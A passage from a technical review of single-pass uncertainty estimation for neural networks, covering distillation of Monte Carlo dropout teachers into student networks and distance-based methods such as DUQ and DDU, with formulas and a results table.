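Calibrated propagation outperformed four samples in less time on all three networks. But on ImageNet, its coverage was nearly the same as that of one pass with mean weights, which takes about a third of the time. The main comparison stops at four samples, where sampling error is still large, so it does not show that the method matches fifty samples.

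Li and colleagues found that first-order expansion beat the Gaussian formulas on almost every measure in networks with two hidden layers, whereas Wieczorek and colleagues found that replacing their Gaussian formulas with first-order expansion made the uncertainty estimates worse. The scaling factors may account for part of this disagreement. Without them, the new rules gave better average coverage than first-order expansion (27.3 against 25.9 per cent) but a slightly worse score on a measure that covers all levels of confidence.

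These results are only indirect evidence about existing dropout networks. Wieczorek and colleagues expect their method to work with other posteriors, but they tested only one, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Their method also roughly doubles the memory for weights and activations. With dropout masks, it would need to store variances only for the activations.

### Training a second network to imitate the sampling

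Distillation does the sampling in advance. A network with dropout, the teacher, makes many predictions for each training input. A second network, the student, has no dropout and learns to output the mean and spread of those predictions in a single pass.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, with extra outputs. For each class score, or each predicted number, the student outputs a mean μ̂ and the logarithm s of a variance. In classification, the loss for one score over M teacher samples ŷ_1, …, ŷ_M is

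(1/M) Σ_t [½ exp(−s)(ŷ_t − μ̂)² + ½ s]

The loss is lowest when the student predicts the mean and variance of the teacher's samples. If the teacher's outputs are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, the best student outputs are the mean μ̂ = 2.1 and the log variance s = log 0.035 ≈ −3.35. For regression, Shen and colleagues use a version with absolute errors, which gives outliers less weight. They also add the ordinary training loss on the true labels.

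The student needs only five teacher samples per image in each training round, because the teacher draws new masks every time and the errors average out over many rounds. To get class probabilities and mutual information, the system adds random noise to the student's final scores 50 times, as Kendall and Gal did for aleatoric uncertainty.

The table compares the student with 50 passes of its teacher. CamVid and VOC2012 are segmentation datasets, and NYU and KITTI are depth datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues used the ranking error to test how well uncertainty orders pixels by their true error. Lower is better in every column.

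| Dataset | Calibration error: teacher | Calibration error: student | Ranking error: teacher | Ranking error: student | Milliseconds: teacher | Milliseconds: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 0.0038 | 0.0022 | 0.0147 | 0.0160 | 1,600 | 78 |
| VOC2012 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 510 | 28 |
| NYU | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.0601 | 0.0606 | 730 | 16 |
| KITTI | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.0070 | 0.0066 | 280 | 7 |

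The student was 18 to 46 times faster than the teacher, even though the teacher cached the layers before its first dropout layer. It was better calibrated on all four datasets and ranked pixels about as well as the teacher or better. It was also slightly more accurate, with a mean intersection over union of 72.7 on VOC2012, compared with the teacher's 69.7. Shen and colleagues suggest that the student outperforms its teacher because the loss discounts noisy examples, as the predicted noise of Kendall and Gal does. A 2016 method that distils only the teacher's average, without its spread, was worse than the teacher on every measure in the segmentation tests.

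Training the student takes extra compute. On CamVid, it trained for 80,000 steps of four images. Each image needed five teacher passes and a training step equivalent to about three more, for a total of about 2.6 million passes. If each later prediction saves 49 passes, the student recovers this compute after about 52,000 images, or half an hour of video at 30 frames per second. Caching makes the recovery time somewhat longer, but the compute used for distillation is still trivial for a camera in constant use.

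Distillation also works with a deep ensemble as the teacher. Shen and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five networks, but the student's uncertainty estimates were worse than with a dropout teacher, probably because the ensemble can supply only five different predictions per image. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that, for accuracy, a Bayesian teacher suits distillation better than an ordinary one, even when each of its predictions comes from a single sample.

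*FoMo X* (2026) adds one small output head to a frozen transformer that detects outliers. The head learns to predict the logarithm of the standard deviation across several dropout passes by minimising the absolute error. This loss pulls the head towards the median of the noisy estimates, which is about 4 per cent below the true standard deviation for ten passes and Gaussian outputs. The number of passes therefore still matters a little during training.

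### Confidence on inputs the student never saw

The student learns the teacher's uncertainty only on the inputs used for distillation. If these are the teacher's training images, the teacher has fitted them closely and its passes mostly give similar predictions, so the student learns to predict too small a spread everywhere.

Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly changing the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the images during distillation. In the CamVid test with predicted noise included, these changes lowered the student's calibration error from 0.0046 to 0.0029, compared with 0.0037 for the teacher. The same changes did not improve the teacher, so the benefit came from showing the student how the teacher behaves on images the teacher had not memorised.

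The student did well in their tests on unfamiliar data. When they left pedestrians and cyclists out of training, its uncertainty for those objects rose more than the teacher's did. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from other cities, both networks did poorly but the student did better. These are all street scenes, however, and altered colours and new cities are mild changes compared with an indoor photograph or a broken camera. The student is an ordinary network whose variance is one more learned output, and nothing in its training forces that output to rise on inputs far from the training data. Kendall and Gal's depth model has a similar output, its predicted noise, which fell slightly when the model received indoor scenes.

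*Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025), a study of online advertising, distilled a model that took 11 passes per prediction into one that took a single pass, and ran the distilled model in production. It needed 9.86 per cent of the original time, close to the expected one eleventh. For predicted clicks, the two models shared more than 80 per cent of the tenth of inputs that each ranked as least uncertain, but only about 60 per cent of the tenth that each ranked as most uncertain, where uncertainty matters most. Random choice would give 10 per cent, so the distilled model had learned a great deal. But a system that sends its most uncertain inputs to a person would send a noticeably different set if it used the distilled model.

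Teams can test for this before deployment by running the teacher with many passes on a few hundred unusual inputs and comparing its uncertainties with the student's. If the two disagree, distilling on a wider range of inputs may help. The extra inputs need no labels, since the teacher supplies the targets.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Some single-pass methods assume that a prediction is doubtful if the input is unlike anything in the training data. They do not approximate the dropout distribution.

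**Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ)** gives each class a centre in the space of the network's features, which are the activations just before the output. The score for a class is

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d² is the average squared distance between the input's features and the class centre, after a learned transformation, and σ sets the scale. An input at distance σ scores 0.61, and one at 3σ scores 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and if even that score is low, the input is far from every class. *probly* notes that the method does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

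**Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU)** keeps the ordinary softmax output. After training, it passes the training set through the network once and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A new input with low density under these Gaussians has high epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

The two-class example from the beginning shows how this works if we treat the input x as the feature. For training inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.15, so x = 10 is almost nine standard deviations from the centre and its density is practically zero. The network's confidence there is still 0.9999997. The density separately flags the input as unusual but doesn't change the prediction, so these methods don't provide the gain in accuracy and log-likelihood that comes from averaging.

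DUQ and DDU both depend on features that preserve distances between inputs. Both methods fail under feature collapse, because a fox with the same features as a dog also gets a high density. DUQ adds a training penalty that controls how quickly the scores change with the input. DDU uses spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. Together with a ResNet's skip connections, this keeps the features of different inputs apart. Valdenegro-Toro considers DDU considerably easier to implement than DUQ and rates the epistemic uncertainty of both highly. An existing network may still need retraining, because the normalisation has to be applied during training.

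Researchers have since applied feature densities to larger outputs. *OCCUQ* (2025) applies DDU to predicting which parts of the three-dimensional space around a vehicle are occupied. It treats each voxel as a separate data point and fits one Gaussian per class, which requires no examples of unfamiliar data and no further training.

*SegWithU* (2026) adds a small head to a frozen, trained medical segmentation network, without the density estimate or any new constraint on the features. The head uses the network's intermediate features to calculate the effect of a fixed set of small perturbations, then produces two uncertainty maps trained with different objectives. Like the head in *FoMo X*, it can be added to a deployed network without changing the network's predictions, but it needs its own training data and estimates sensitivity to the chosen perturbations, not the spread of a posterior.
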